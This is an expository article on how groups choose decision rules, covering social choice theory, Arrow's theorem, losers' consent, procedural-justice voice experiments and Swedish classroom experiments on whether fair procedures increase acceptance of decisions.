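# Which group decision procedures members accept: evidence on voting, deliberation and consensus, and its use in AI alignment

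## What it means for a group to accept a decision

A group decision procedure turns the differing wishes of a group's members into one choice that binds them all. Families, juries, firms, villages and states use such procedures. In the common ones, members vote, talk until nobody objects, draw lots, or leave the choice to someone else. Economists and mathematicians working in social choice theory study what these procedures can and cannot do. Psychologists and political scientists study how members react afterwards, especially those who did not get what they wanted. Anyone choosing a procedure needs both kinds of research, and that now includes developers who train AI models on the judgements of many people who disagree.

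### Nine members, three options, three winners

Suppose a committee of nine must choose among three options, A, B and C. Four members rank A first, B second and C last. Three rank C first, B second and A last. The other two rank B first, C second and A last.

Under plurality voting, each member votes for one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. A wins with four votes, against three for C and two for B. The committee could instead eliminate the option with the fewest first places and hold a runoff between the other two. B is then eliminated, its two supporters vote for C, and C beats A by five to four. The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives an option two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for a last place. B wins with 11 points, against 8 each for A and C.

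| Rule | Winner | Members who get their first choice | Their second choice | Their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Runoff | C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Borda count | B | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Plurality gives the most members their favourite option, but it also leaves the most members, five of the nine, with their last choice. Under the Borda count, only two members get their favourite, but nobody gets their last choice.

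The ballots are identical in all three cases, but the aggregation rule, the arithmetic that turns ballots into one group decision, changes. The ballot format, or what a voter has to fill in, can matter just as much. In approval voting, members tick every option they find acceptable. If each member ticks their top two, B gets nine ticks, C five and A four. If each ticks only their favourite, A wins again.

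Another test is to compare the options two at a time. B beats A by five votes to four and C by six to three. Because B wins every comparison it is in, social choice theorists call it the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet. A, the plurality winner, loses to both B and C.

A group can't always choose the Condorcet winner, because there may not be one. If the three members who like C best changed their minds about the other two options and put A second and B last, A would beat B by seven to two, B would beat C by six to three, and C would still beat A by five to four. Whatever the committee chose, a majority would prefer something else. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

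### Arrow's theorem and what it leaves open

Borda, Condorcet and their successors took particular rules and studied their faults. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, worked in the other direction: he wrote down what one might ask of any rule and looked for rules that qualify. His answer appeared in 1951. The five conditions, in the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, are:

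- Unrestricted domain: the rule yields a result for every possible combination of members' rankings. With ties allowed there are 13 ways to rank three options, so nine members can produce more than ten billion combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y.
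- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group's ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how the members rank x against y, and not on where they place some third option.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule satisfies all five.

Deciding every pair of options by majority vote meets four of the conditions but breaks social ordering, as the committee's cycle shows. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks independence. In the altered committee, B moves on three ballots, but every member still ranks A and C in the same order. The Borda totals for A and C nevertheless change from 8 each to 11 for A and 8 for C, and A replaces B as the winner. Plurality also breaks independence. If the two members who favour B moved C to the top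 of their original ballots, C would overtake A by five votes to four, though no member had changed their mind about A and C. Making one member a dictator satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

Groups can still choose under Arrow's theorem, but every rule they could use violates at least one of his five conditions. The theorem does not establish which violation matters least, and Arrow himself called the conditions "value judgments". The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an illusion, since no rule can be used to find such a will. Critics reply that nobody has good reason to insist on all five conditions in every case.

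The replies loosen different conditions. For example, a group may know in advance that some rankings will not occur. In the original committee, the options can be placed on a line with B in the middle as a compromise, and nobody ranks B last. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles when preferences line up this way. The cycle above appeared only once three members ranked B last.

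Loosening the social ordering requirement helps less. Allan Gibbard examined rules under which the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every additional rule this allows gives each member of some subset of the group a veto. If all nine members in the example have a veto, the committee decides nothing, because no option has unanimous backing over any other.

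A last way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to have members grade each option instead of ranking them. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add up the strength of different people's preferences. Combining grades requires assuming that one member's "good" means roughly the same as another's.

The nine members still need a basis for choosing a rule. An obvious one is which results they will accept and how those results must be reached, which researchers can measure.

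### Four measures of acceptance

"Acceptance" covers at least four things that come apart in practice, and studies that seem to disagree have often measured different ones.

Satisfaction is how content a member is with the outcome or the process. A typical question is "How satisfied are you with the result?", and national surveys ask how satisfied people are with the way democracy works in their country. Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* that answers to the national question also reflect opinions of the economy and the current government.

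Decision acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision, whether or not one likes it. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) asked Swedish participants, "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" and had them answer on a seven-point scale. Someone whose preferred option lost could score low on satisfaction and still score high on this item. But the question combines accepting with complying, so someone who would comply resentfully has no obvious place on the scale.

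Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the group decided in a fair and rightful way. Surveys mostly measure it by asking about fairness. The same Swedish experiments asked, "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?" The answer describes the respondent's impression. Esaiasson and colleagues complain that researchers in their field often write "procedures" when they mean people's opinions of procedures, which makes it unclear whether changing the actual procedures would have any effect.

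Compliance is what members do after a decision, whether they pay the charge, turn up for the work and stop campaigning, or walk out. Surveys can only ask about it in advance. Some of the Swedish participants placed themselves on a scale from complying with the decision to working against it, and election researchers ask people how likely they are to join a protest. Respondents don't have to act on their answers, so the answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior.

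People can find an election result unacceptable without being inclined to protest against it, so two of these measures can differ widely. *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?* (Blais, Bol and Plescia, 2026) reports a March 2024 survey of 5,370 German adults. Each respondent rated the acceptability of five invented but plausible election results, including the governing coalition and chancellor, on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents rated 55% of the results below the midpoint but leaned towards joining a protest against only 23%, or roughly two in five of those they had rated below it. The researchers asked about protest only when a respondent rated a result below five, and otherwise recorded willingness to protest as zero. Among respondents who answered both questions, the correlation between acceptance and willingness to protest was only −0.26.

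For a long time, researchers seldom tested decision acceptance directly. In 2009, Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found 52 that had experimentally varied the procedure, only three of which examined acceptance of the decision. Much of the older confidence that fair procedures lead people to accept decisions therefore rests on correlations between one opinion and another. Those correlations are hard to interpret because outcome favourability, the degree to which a decision matches what a member wanted, can influence every answer a member gives.

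### Input, throughput and output

Members who call a decision illegitimate may be objecting to different things. Political scientists sort these objections with three terms developed largely for the European Union, where voters are far removed from the officials who decide. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) defines input legitimacy in terms of citizens' participation and whether those who govern respond to it. Output legitimacy concerns whether the policy works. Throughput legitimacy concerns the process in between, including whether decision-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open to outsiders.

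In the nine-member committee, a complaint that the ballot had no room for second choices is about input. A complaint that the chair counted the ballots in private is about throughput. A complaint that the committee picked B and B wasted money is about output.

Schmidt and Wood argue that good results can make up for limited participation, and wide participation can make up for poor results. A well-run process cannot compensate for a lack of either, but a badly run one can discredit a decision that has both. For example, an honest count will not satisfy people who had no vote, but a fraudulent count discredits an election even if everyone voted.

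Fricker, Wellings and Zai (2024), in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, drew on four Swiss studies and found that whether citizens judge input, throughput and output separately depends on how familiar the procedure is. Citizens formed one overall impression of routine votes, but they judged the three separately in participatory budgeting, which was new to them and in which residents vote on which local projects a fixed public budget will pay for. A fair process did not fully make up for an outcome people disliked, which fits the asymmetry in the theory. A single survey question may therefore be enough for a familiar vote but lose information about a new one. Haesevoets, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a multifaceted measure of perceived legitimacy of participatory governance*, offer a six-item measure with two questions for each component, which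 they tested on 4,583 people.

### Thinking a decision rightful does not make it so

Schmidt and Wood use the three terms as standards by which an observer judges an institution, while survey researchers use them to describe what respondents believe. Because the words are the same, it is easy to confuse perceived legitimacy ("the members think this was legitimate") with normative legitimacy ("this was legitimate"), but neither implies the other.

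Suppose the chair of the committee wants B, reads the ballots in private and only then announces that the committee will use the Borda count. Nobody ends up with their last choice or knows what the chair did, and all nine might mistakenly call the decision fair. Robert MacCoun, reviewing the psychology of fair procedures in 2005, warned that people's attachment to such procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". People also commonly make the opposite error of suspecting a procedure that was fair. Blais and colleagues cite several studies in which supporters of losing parties were more likely to suspect fraud. Because this suspicion follows defeat so regularly, it is poor evidence of whether the count was honest.

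Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision rightful, if not people's opinion of it. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that a fair procedure is enough. People who disagree about justice still need common laws, and a majority vote respects them as equals because it takes account of each person's opinion and gives none extra weight. If the result also had to be just, they would be back to disagreeing about what justice requires. Thomas Christiano similarly argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democratic decisions bind even when they are wrong, because democracy treats people as equals in a way that everybody can see. But he holds that a majority's authority does not extend to stripping some members of that equality, for instance by taking away their right to vote.

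David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone does not make a procedure legitimate, because a coin toss is also fair and few people believe a group could decide its laws that way without losing anything. He concludes that a legitimate procedure must also tend to reach good decisions, or at least better ones than chance would. He still rejects rule by experts, since a person may know best and have no right to command the rest. Nor does he require every decision to be correct, since a jury's verdict can bind even when it is wrong. Waldron's side has a decent reply, which is that a vote is fair in a different way because it gives everyone equal influence, whereas a coin toss ignores what everyone thinks.

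In the committee example, plurality, the runoff and the Borda count all treat the nine members alike and the three options alike, so equal treatment is no reason to choose one rule over another. Someone who thinks a fair procedure is enough seems bound to accept whichever option wins under the rule the committee fixed beforehand, even A, which a majority ranks last. Someone who agrees with Estlund would first want to know which rule tends to find the better option, which a survey of the members' feelings can't show.

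### Losers' consent

Members who got what they wanted have little reason to find fault with the procedure, so their approval is weak evidence about it. The harder test is how the members who lost respond. *Losers' Consent*, a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and three colleagues, is about this response. Tomic and colleagues follow the book's definition and divide losers' consent into three parts: losers accept the result, recognise the winners' right to carry out their policies, and abide by those policies.

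According to its project page at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, *Losers' Consent* compared voters in 18 old democracies and 15 post-Communist countries, using surveys from 1999 and 2000. Voters on the losing side gave the political system less support than winners on every dimension, including belief in the core principles of democracy. Losing damaged support more in the newer democracies, which the book attributes to voters there not having learned to lose yet. *Free and fair or fraudulent and forged* (Moehler, 2005), which covered more than 20,000 respondents in 12 African countries, also found that losers trusted institutions less than winners did and were less inclined to consent to the government's authority.

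The gap between election winners and losers depends on what is measured. Tomic and colleagues examined 35 elections in 30 countries, plus two cases, in New Zealand and Chile, where the result came out while a survey was under way. Winners and losers differed markedly in their satisfaction with democracy, especially where voters intensely disliked the other side. They differed only slightly on whether the majority's will should override minority rights and whether strong leaders may bend the rules, and hostility between the camps did not widen this gap. Many earlier studies had treated losers' dissatisfaction as a refusal to consent, and this result suggests that they overstated the danger. However, the questions are rather abstract, and a person can endorse majority rule in general but object to what a particular majority decides.

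Consent looked more fragile in the German survey, which showed respondents particular majorities. Supporters of the Greens gave an average acceptance score of 5.52 to governments without the far-right AfD and 2.46 to governments with it, and their willingness to protest rose from 1.39 to 4.95. AfD supporters reacted similarly but far more mildly to the Greens in government, with acceptance falling from 5.02 to 4.42. Across the whole sample, how well a respondent's least-liked party did predicted acceptance and protest better than how well their favorite party did. Blais and colleagues had expected the reverse. The elections were hypothetical, and the random coalitions sometimes combined parties that would never govern together, which probably lowered acceptance. Some respondents may also have rejected a government because they thought it threatened democracy, rather than because their side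 had lost.

The weight of the least-liked option affects how one should count losers. If a loser is anyone who wanted a different result, plurality leaves five losers on the committee, the runoff six and the Borda count seven. But all seven Borda losers get their second choice, while all five plurality losers get their last. If the German pattern holds for small groups choosing among options, which that survey did not test, the Borda count could create the most losers and still be the rule whose losers consent most readily.

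## Being heard without deciding: the voice experiments

Unlike the losers on the nine-member committee, defendants in court and employees whose managers set their targets have no vote. The most they can get is voice, the chance to state their view before someone else decides. In the 1970s psychologists began testing whether voice alone changes how people judge a decision. It usually does, even when the decision goes against them, and researchers call this the fair process effect.

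### Control over the hearing and control over the verdict

John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, studied disputes that the parties hand to an outsider. In *Procedural Justice* (1975) they divided control over a dispute into two parts. Process control is a party's influence over which evidence and arguments the outsider hears. Decision control is a party's influence over the result itself. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, sorts the common procedures by who holds each:

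| Procedure | Who controls the presentation of the case | Who controls the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties, with a mediator | The parties |
| Adversary trial | The parties | The judge |
| Inquisitorial trial, in its pure form | The judge | The judge |

The two kinds of trial differ only in process control, so comparing them tests how much people value having a say when they have no power over the verdict.

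*Procedural Justice*, a 1977 review by Diamond and Zeisel that shares the book's title, describes how Thibaut and Walker made the comparison. Thibaut and Walker accused students of illegal business espionage. They led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and gave the rest no indication. Each student then went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial and heard a verdict of guilty or not guilty. When asked afterwards about satisfaction and fairness, both the accused and the onlookers favoured the adversary trial.

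Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), looking back on these experiments, report that people considered a procedure fairer if it let them argue their case, even when they got a poor result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, also credit Thibaut and Walker with showing that the procedure influenced how people reacted to the outcome and what they thought of those responsible for it.

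A further experiment separately tested three features of the adversary trial: there are two lawyers instead of one, each lawyer sides with a client instead of the judge, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each feature raised the satisfaction of the accused by the same amount. Onlookers cared only that there were two lawyers. A procedure can therefore look fair to onlookers but lack features that matter to the people going through it.

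Students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversary trial when they could choose among four procedures, although French and German courts do not use it. Diamond and Zeisel found this impressive but seriously doubted the larger conclusion that Anglo-American trials are better. The participants were college students, who may be less willing than other people to hand power to a judge. Thibaut and Walker had also exaggerated the difference between the systems. In a real European court, lawyers suggest evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished, whereas the judge in the experiments sometimes controlled everything. The results are weak evidence about which country has the better courts, but stronger evidence that people dislike having almost no say.

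### A say that comes too late to matter

A defendant who presents evidence may change the verdict, so someone who cared only about winning would also prefer the adversary trial. An experimenter can separate the wish to be heard from the wish to win only by offering people a say that cannot affect the result.

Allan Lind, who had worked with Thibaut and Walker, published an experiment with Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley in 1990. Students had to draw up class schedules, and the experimenter set a goal for how many to complete. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal. Others could comment only after learning the goal and hearing that it would not change. The rest received the goal without any chance to comment.

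Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. The students who spoke afterwards knew that nothing they said could alter the goal, so the prospect of a better result can't explain why they judged the procedure fairer than students who had no say. That prospect may help explain why speaking beforehand raised ratings further, and the students' sense of control accounted for some, but not all, of the benefit of voice.

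The gap between speaking after the decision and not speaking at all can be read as the value of being heard. The gap between speaking before and speaking after is harder to interpret. It may reflect respect as well as influence, because asking for someone's opinion before deciding is more respectful than asking once it is too late. The stakes were also low, since a student with an unwelcome goal loses very little. An employer who invited comments on redundancies already decided might get a worse reception.

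### Two explanations for wanting a say

Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation was that people who must give up the decision want to keep control of the evidence because this improves their chances of a good result. In the instrumental model, as Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) describe it, people care about how favourable their outcomes are and think of outcomes as material gains and losses.

The best support for the instrumental explanation comes from an experiment in which students learned that the evidence favoured them, that it went against them, or that they would find out later. *Procedure*, a 1976 article by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues in Thibaut and Walker's group, summarises the results. All three sets of students ranked the adversary procedure first, but their views of the procedures also reflected self-interest. Students with the evidence on their side liked procedures in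 which an official investigates more than the other students did. Those with the evidence against them liked adversary trials and bargaining more, since these let them do more to help themselves. The instrumental explanation accounts for this difference and for the preference for speaking before a decision, but it has trouble explaining why comments made after the decision is final would matter.

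A test that varied both process control and decision control also counts against the idea that people want a hearing mainly to make up for losing the decision. In that experiment, 119 students went through a staged conflict and received either a binding ruling or one they were free to reject. If the idea were right, students who could reject the ruling should have cared less about process control, but they did not, and both groups judged procedures with more of it fairer.

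Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler instead proposed a relational explanation. People depend on groups that could also neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of their standing in the group in how those in charge treat them. According to Lind and colleagues, people judge whether the authority is neutral, means well by them and recognises their status. An invitation to speak is a sign of status even if it doesn't affect the decision, which fits the ratings from students who spoke too late to change it.

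The relational explanation also predicts that voice will matter more to people who care more about their standing in the group, and on the whole it does. MacCoun cites experiments and surveys in which fair treatment had more effect on people who identified strongly with the group, felt included in it, or had a strong need to belong. It had less effect on members of minorities who identified strongly with their own community and weakly with the wider society. A fair hearing may therefore fail to reconcile a divided group, because the people it needs to win over may be those who care least about their standing in it. The explanation also implies that who is listening matters, so the experiments with human authorities do not settle whether people can feel heard by an AI interviewer.

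What real litigants say largely fits the relational explanation. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by requiring arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000, though the parties could reject the arbitrator's award. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which give nobody a hearing, and did not reduce the number of trials. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, reports that litigants on both sides rated telling their side of the story above winning or keeping costs down. Some may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they mainly wanted money, but the fall in settlements does not depend on their answers.

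MacCoun concludes that the effect of voice has held up very well, but that Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation for it has held up less well. This seems right, though the explanation shouldn't be discarded altogether, because students did prefer procedures that helped their own side and preferred to speak while they could still affect the decision.

### From a fair hearing to an accepted decision

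Fairness ratings measure perceived legitimacy, not acceptance, so the more useful evidence comes from people who were free to accept or reject a result.

Litigants in compulsory arbitration can reject the award and go to trial. MacCoun describes a study by Lind and three colleagues that pooled such cases from federal courts in nine states. Litigants' perceptions of the procedure's fairness predicted acceptance more strongly than the size of the award did. The standardised coefficients, which put the two influences on a common scale, were 0.47 for perceived fairness and 0.20 for award size.

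Tyler and Yuen Huo asked Californians about their encounters with the police and the courts and found a similar pattern for acceptance. The coefficients were 0.46 for trust in the authority, 0.32 for fair treatment and only 0.09 for a fair outcome. All three were only weakly related to a direct measure of compliance, with coefficients of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. To explain the difference, Tyler and Huo argue that fear of force or punishment can also make people comply.

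These studies all start from people's opinions of the procedure rather than from the procedure itself. According to Esaiasson and colleagues, the psychologist Kees van den Bos proposed calling the effect of the actual procedure on fairness judgements the "voice effect" and keeping "fair process effect" for the effect of those judgements on people's reactions. The class schedule experiment tested the first effect and the arbitration study tested the second.

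Anyone designing a procedure relies on both links, so their strengths multiply. If each had a standardised strength of 0.4, which would be respectable in this kind of research, the actual procedure would affect acceptance with a strength of only 0.16.

### When a say stops helping

Voice can also backfire. People who keep stating their views and keep getting a poor result can end up less satisfied than people who were never asked. Robert Folger, a psychologist who ran some of the early experiments on voice and pay, called this the frustration effect. An invitation to speak suggests that someone may listen, so when nothing changes, people have a second grievance on top of the bad result and may decide that the consultation was a sham. MacCoun cites work by Folger and colleagues in which people's sense of justice also shifted with other people's judgments of how the rewards had been shared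 out.

The frustration effect seems to conflict with the finding that even a useless say improves fairness ratings. One difference is that the students commented only once, on one goal, and had no history of being ignored by that experimenter. They also knew that their comments came too late, so nobody had raised their hopes. On this reading, a group that consults its members but never acts on what they say will seem fairer to them at first and frustrate them later. Most experiments in this research last a single session, so they would miss the later frustration.

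Van den Bos, working with Lind and others, found a different limit by varying whether participants knew what another participant had received. Those who didn't know judged their own outcome largely by the procedure, and were happier with it if they had had a say. Those who knew compared the two outcomes, and the procedure mattered much less. This finding became part of fairness heuristic theory, one of the main accounts in Cropanzano (2001) of how people judge fairness. According to the theory, people want to know whether they got what they deserved, and when they can't find out directly, they take a fair procedure as a clue.

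Moral conviction can have a similar effect. MacCoun describes research by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which people judged a criminal verdict partly by the trial's fairness when the case was ambiguous. When they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they called a conviction unfair no matter how fairly the court had run the trial.

### Judges and committees

Nearly all of these experiments involve an authority and an individual who has to live with its ruling. Esaiasson and colleagues distinguish such rulings, like the refusal of a building permit, from policies that affect many people at once, like a tax rise, and note that most research on fair procedures concerns rulings on individuals. *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) similarly notes that the classic work on voice dealt with legal arrangements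 rather than groups making democratic decisions.

The difference could matter in several ways. A committee member who speaks before a vote is addressing people who share the decision, and unlike a defendant, she has a vote herself. She may also infer something different about her standing from being heard by eight equals than from being heard by a judge. If she belongs to a permanent minority, Folger's work would predict frustration, because she will state her case and lose at meeting after meeting.

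Van den Bos's result also gives a reason to expect voice to have less effect in groups. Litigants seldom know what others in their position received. Committee members all live with the same decision and can usually tell who wanted it, so they have less need to judge the outcome by the procedure. None of the experiments above tested this. But Esaiasson and colleagues point out that even in many laboratory studies of individual rulings, getting the preferred outcome had a far larger effect than the procedure, and that the researchers treated this as a routine check that their experiment had worked.

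## Swedish classrooms: voting, discussing or letting the teacher decide

Political scientists at the University of Gothenburg ran experiments in school classes with money to spend, to find out whether voting, discussion or both make a group's decision seem fairer. Like members of a committee, classmates know one another, live with the same decision and meet again afterwards. Voting and discussion each made the decision seem fairer, and voting had the larger effect. But the procedure made little difference to how willing people were to accept the decision, while getting the outcome they preferred made a large difference.

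### A party or a donation

In spring 2009, Persson and colleagues visited 12 high school classes in Gothenburg, with 215 students in total. They offered each class about $15 per student, which the class could either donate entirely to charity or keep and spend together on whatever it liked.

The researchers randomly assigned three classes to each of four procedures. In six classes, the students decided by secret ballot under majority rule. In the other six, the teacher decided, and the researchers told the students that the teacher had extra information and was free to choose either option. Three classes in each group first discussed the choice, usually for about 20 minutes. The experimenters asked for reasons and gave everyone a chance to speak, and they reported that no student stayed silent. Some students mentioned people abroad who lacked medical care, and others mentioned classmates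 from poorer homes who could join a school trip if the class kept the money.

Afterwards the students rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The mean ratings were:

| | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Students vote | 5.93 (54 students) | 6.02 (42 students) |
| Teacher decides | 4.80 (68 students) | 3.64 (50 students) |

Voting raised the rating by 2.4 points in classes that had no discussion and by 1.1 points in classes that had one. Discussion raised the rating by 1.2 points when the teacher decided. When the class voted, the rating was 0.1 points lower with discussion than without, a difference well within chance.

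The gain from discussion when the teacher decided resembles the voice effect, since the students knew the teacher could ignore everything they said. This result is the less secure of the two, because the gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069) when the researchers treated the seven possible answers as ordered categories instead of equally spaced numbers.

Some theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a decision is legitimate only if free and equal people could have agreed to it by reasoning together. Fairness ratings can't refute this claim, because it is about normative legitimacy, but they count against the idea that members will find a vote less fair if no discussion came before it. However, the students chose between two options that they could understand at once. A class choosing among ten complicated proposals might have cared more about discussing them first.

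### Felt influence and the quality of the decision

Persson and colleagues tested two explanations for the higher ratings. Voting and discussion might make people feel they influenced the decision, or might persuade them that the group had decided well. The students also answered the questions "How much did you feel that you could influence the decision?" and "What do you think about the decision that the class made?", again on seven-point scales. The researchers then estimated how much of each procedure's advantage over the teacher deciding alone was explained by each answer.

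Felt influence accounted for about 0.95 points of the advantage of voting, whether or not the class had discussed the matter first. It also accounted for 0.81 of the 0.82 points of advantage that discussion before a teacher's decision had after adjusting for differences between the students. Judged quality accounted for none of these advantages, since its estimates were all slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

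Together, the two answers explain less than half of the advantage of voting. Perhaps students also valued a procedure that counted everyone equally. In a class of 18, a single vote rarely changes the result, so students could feel influential without having much influence.

The test of decision quality was rather weak. A student who wanted a party could call the donation a bad decision without thinking that the class had reasoned badly, and there is no correct answer to whether a class should give its money away. The evidence for felt influence is also limited, because the researchers could randomly assign the procedures but not the feelings of influence. Students rated influence and fairness on the same questionnaire, so someone annoyed by the exercise could have rated both lower.

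The experiment's main weakness is that it had only three classes per procedure. Students in one class share a teacher, a mood and a history, so 215 students in 12 classes provide much less information than 215 people assigned individually. One popular teacher could noticeably shift a procedure's average, although the researchers adjusted for students' trust in their teachers. Even considerable noise of this kind would not explain the gap between 3.64 and 6.02, but it might explain the smaller effect of discussion. The fairness ratings also come from a single question.

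Five of the six teachers who decided for their class chose what most of their students wanted, so the experiment provides little evidence about how students respond to being overruled. The one class that was overruled did not give significantly lower ratings than the other classes under the same procedure, but one class is far too few to draw a conclusion from.

### Fairer in the students' eyes, but no easier to accept

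That analysis covered only fairness. Esaiasson and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, also analysed decision acceptance, using the question about willingness to "accept and comply". They report 27 main experiments and one further test. Three of the 27 appear to use the same 12 classes as the earlier analysis, since the article describes 12 classes with 215 students and the numbers in each comparison match the table above.

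In the Swedish classes, voting instead of leaving the decision to the teacher raised perceived fairness by 0.273 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.6 points on the original seven-point scale. It had no statistically detectable effect on acceptance (−0.040). Discussion before the teacher decided raised perceived fairness by 0.166, but it also had no detectable effect on acceptance (0.015). Getting the option they wanted raised students' acceptance by 0.262.

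The students who voted thought the procedure was much fairer but were no more willing to go along with the decision. This is evidence against using fairness ratings as a stand-in for acceptance. The result may partly reflect the low stakes, because few students have a strong reason to resist a donation or a party.

The other experiments covered more procedures and more kinds of people. Nine of the 27 were field experiments in which classes decided about real money. The other 18 were vignette experiments, in which people read about an invented decision and imagined that it affected them. Participants gave their own view of a proposal, such as banning religious symbols in their municipality's schools, then read what the decision was and whether local experts, elected politicians or voters in a referendum had made it. Other experiments compared versions of one procedure, such as secret and open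 ballots.

The 27 experiments are not fully independent, because they came from only 12 rounds of data collection and some reused the same participants. Most participants were Swedish high school students.

### Why a fairer procedure changes so little

The researchers' causal model keeps the two familiar links, from the actual procedure to perceived fairness and from perceived fairness to acceptance. It adds two effects of outcome favourability. People who get what they want judge the process to be fairer, and they are more willing to accept the decision whatever they think of the process.

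One vignette experiment shows how the estimates combine. The researchers approached travellers at Gothenburg's central station and asked them about the ban on religious symbols. For 312 of these people, they compared a decision by referendum with a decision by expert administrators:

- Deciding by referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285.
- Moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale went with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance.
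- The effect of the procedure through perceived fairness was therefore 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108.
- The referendum's remaining direct effect on acceptance was −0.011, which left a total of 0.097.

By the same calculation, getting the preferred decision increased acceptance about four times as much as holding a referendum did. It raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which contributed 0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074 to acceptance, and it also raised acceptance directly by 0.323, for a total of 0.397.

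The referendum raised perceived fairness by less than a third of the scale, which in turn raised acceptance by a smaller amount. On these estimates, even moving everyone from "not fair at all" to "very fair" would raise acceptance by only 0.378, slightly less than winning did.

The other experiments followed a similar pattern. Taking the middle value of the 27 published estimates for each link gives the following picture:

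| Effect | Station experiment | Median of 27 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.130 | −0.130 to 0.285 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.395 | 0.266 to 0.605 |
| Outcome on perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.123 to 0.390 |
| Outcome on acceptance, directly | 0.323 | 0.258 | 0.031 to 0.385 |
| Procedure on acceptance, in total | 0.097 | 0.039 | −0.041 to 0.175 |
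| Outcome on acceptance, in total | 0.397 | 0.344 | 0.113 to 0.526 |

The station experiment was thus a favourable case for procedure. Procedure had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in only seven of the 27 experiments, whereas the outcome had one in all 27. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice that of procedure. This seems too low, since a ratio of two is close to the smallest in their results.

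The estimated effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, 0.378, may be too high. The researchers assumed that perceived fairness affects acceptance but not the reverse, which they concede is probably too simple. A person who is content with a result may call the process fair afterwards. If so, part of the 0.378 reflects the effect of acceptance on perceived fairness, and improving perceived fairness would increase acceptance even less. The total effects of procedure don't depend on this assumption, because the researchers randomly assigned people to different procedures and compared them.

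To check whether the pattern came from using students and invented controversies, the researchers ran another experiment with 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited Swedish panel. It concerned a ban on begging, which was a national dispute at the time. Deciding by referendum instead of in the municipal council raised perceived fairness by 0.123, but its total effect on acceptance was 0.024 and not significant, compared with 0.416 for the outcome. With differently worded questions about fairness and compliance, the total effects were 0.004 for procedure and 0.377 for the outcome.

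### Real money and a rigged vote

The overall result hides a gap between the vignettes, where the median total effect of the outcome was about 0.40, and the classroom field experiments, where it was only 0.20. The choice of issue doesn't explain the gap, because two small vignette experiments asked students to imagine the same choice between charity and a celebration and found effects of 0.51 and 0.53. People seem to resist a decision more readily in a vignette than among classmates. In a class that votes, students who win also agree with most of their classmates, so the classroom figures combine the effects of winning and of being in the majority, which the vignettes can separate.

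The outcome had a smaller effect in the field experiments, but procedure did not have a larger one. Its median total effect was 0.015. The clear exception was an experiment in which the experimenters openly cheated in some classes by intervening on behalf of the losing option after a vote and making the students vote again. Acceptance of the decision was 0.135 higher in classes that had an honest vote, a difference about half the size of the outcome's effect in the same experiment.

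None of the other 11 comparisons between versions of the same procedure showed a significant total effect on acceptance. They included secret against open ballots, calm against spiteful debate, high against low turnout, and elected representatives against ones chosen by lot. The choice between experts and elected representatives rarely mattered either. This fits the claim about throughput legitimacy that a bad process can spoil a decision more easily than a good process can rescue one, though a single experiment with a rigged vote is weak evidence for it.

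### The same question in Norway, Finland and the European Union

Later survey experiments outside Sweden mostly gave the same result about the outcome. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017), Sveinung Arnesen, a political scientist at the University of Bergen in Norway, separately varied whether people had influence over a decision and whether it went their way. He reports that respondents found decisions much more acceptable when they got the outcome they wanted, while influence generally made no difference. He takes this as support for "stealth democracy", the idea that citizens prefer little involvement in decisions as long as the results suit them.

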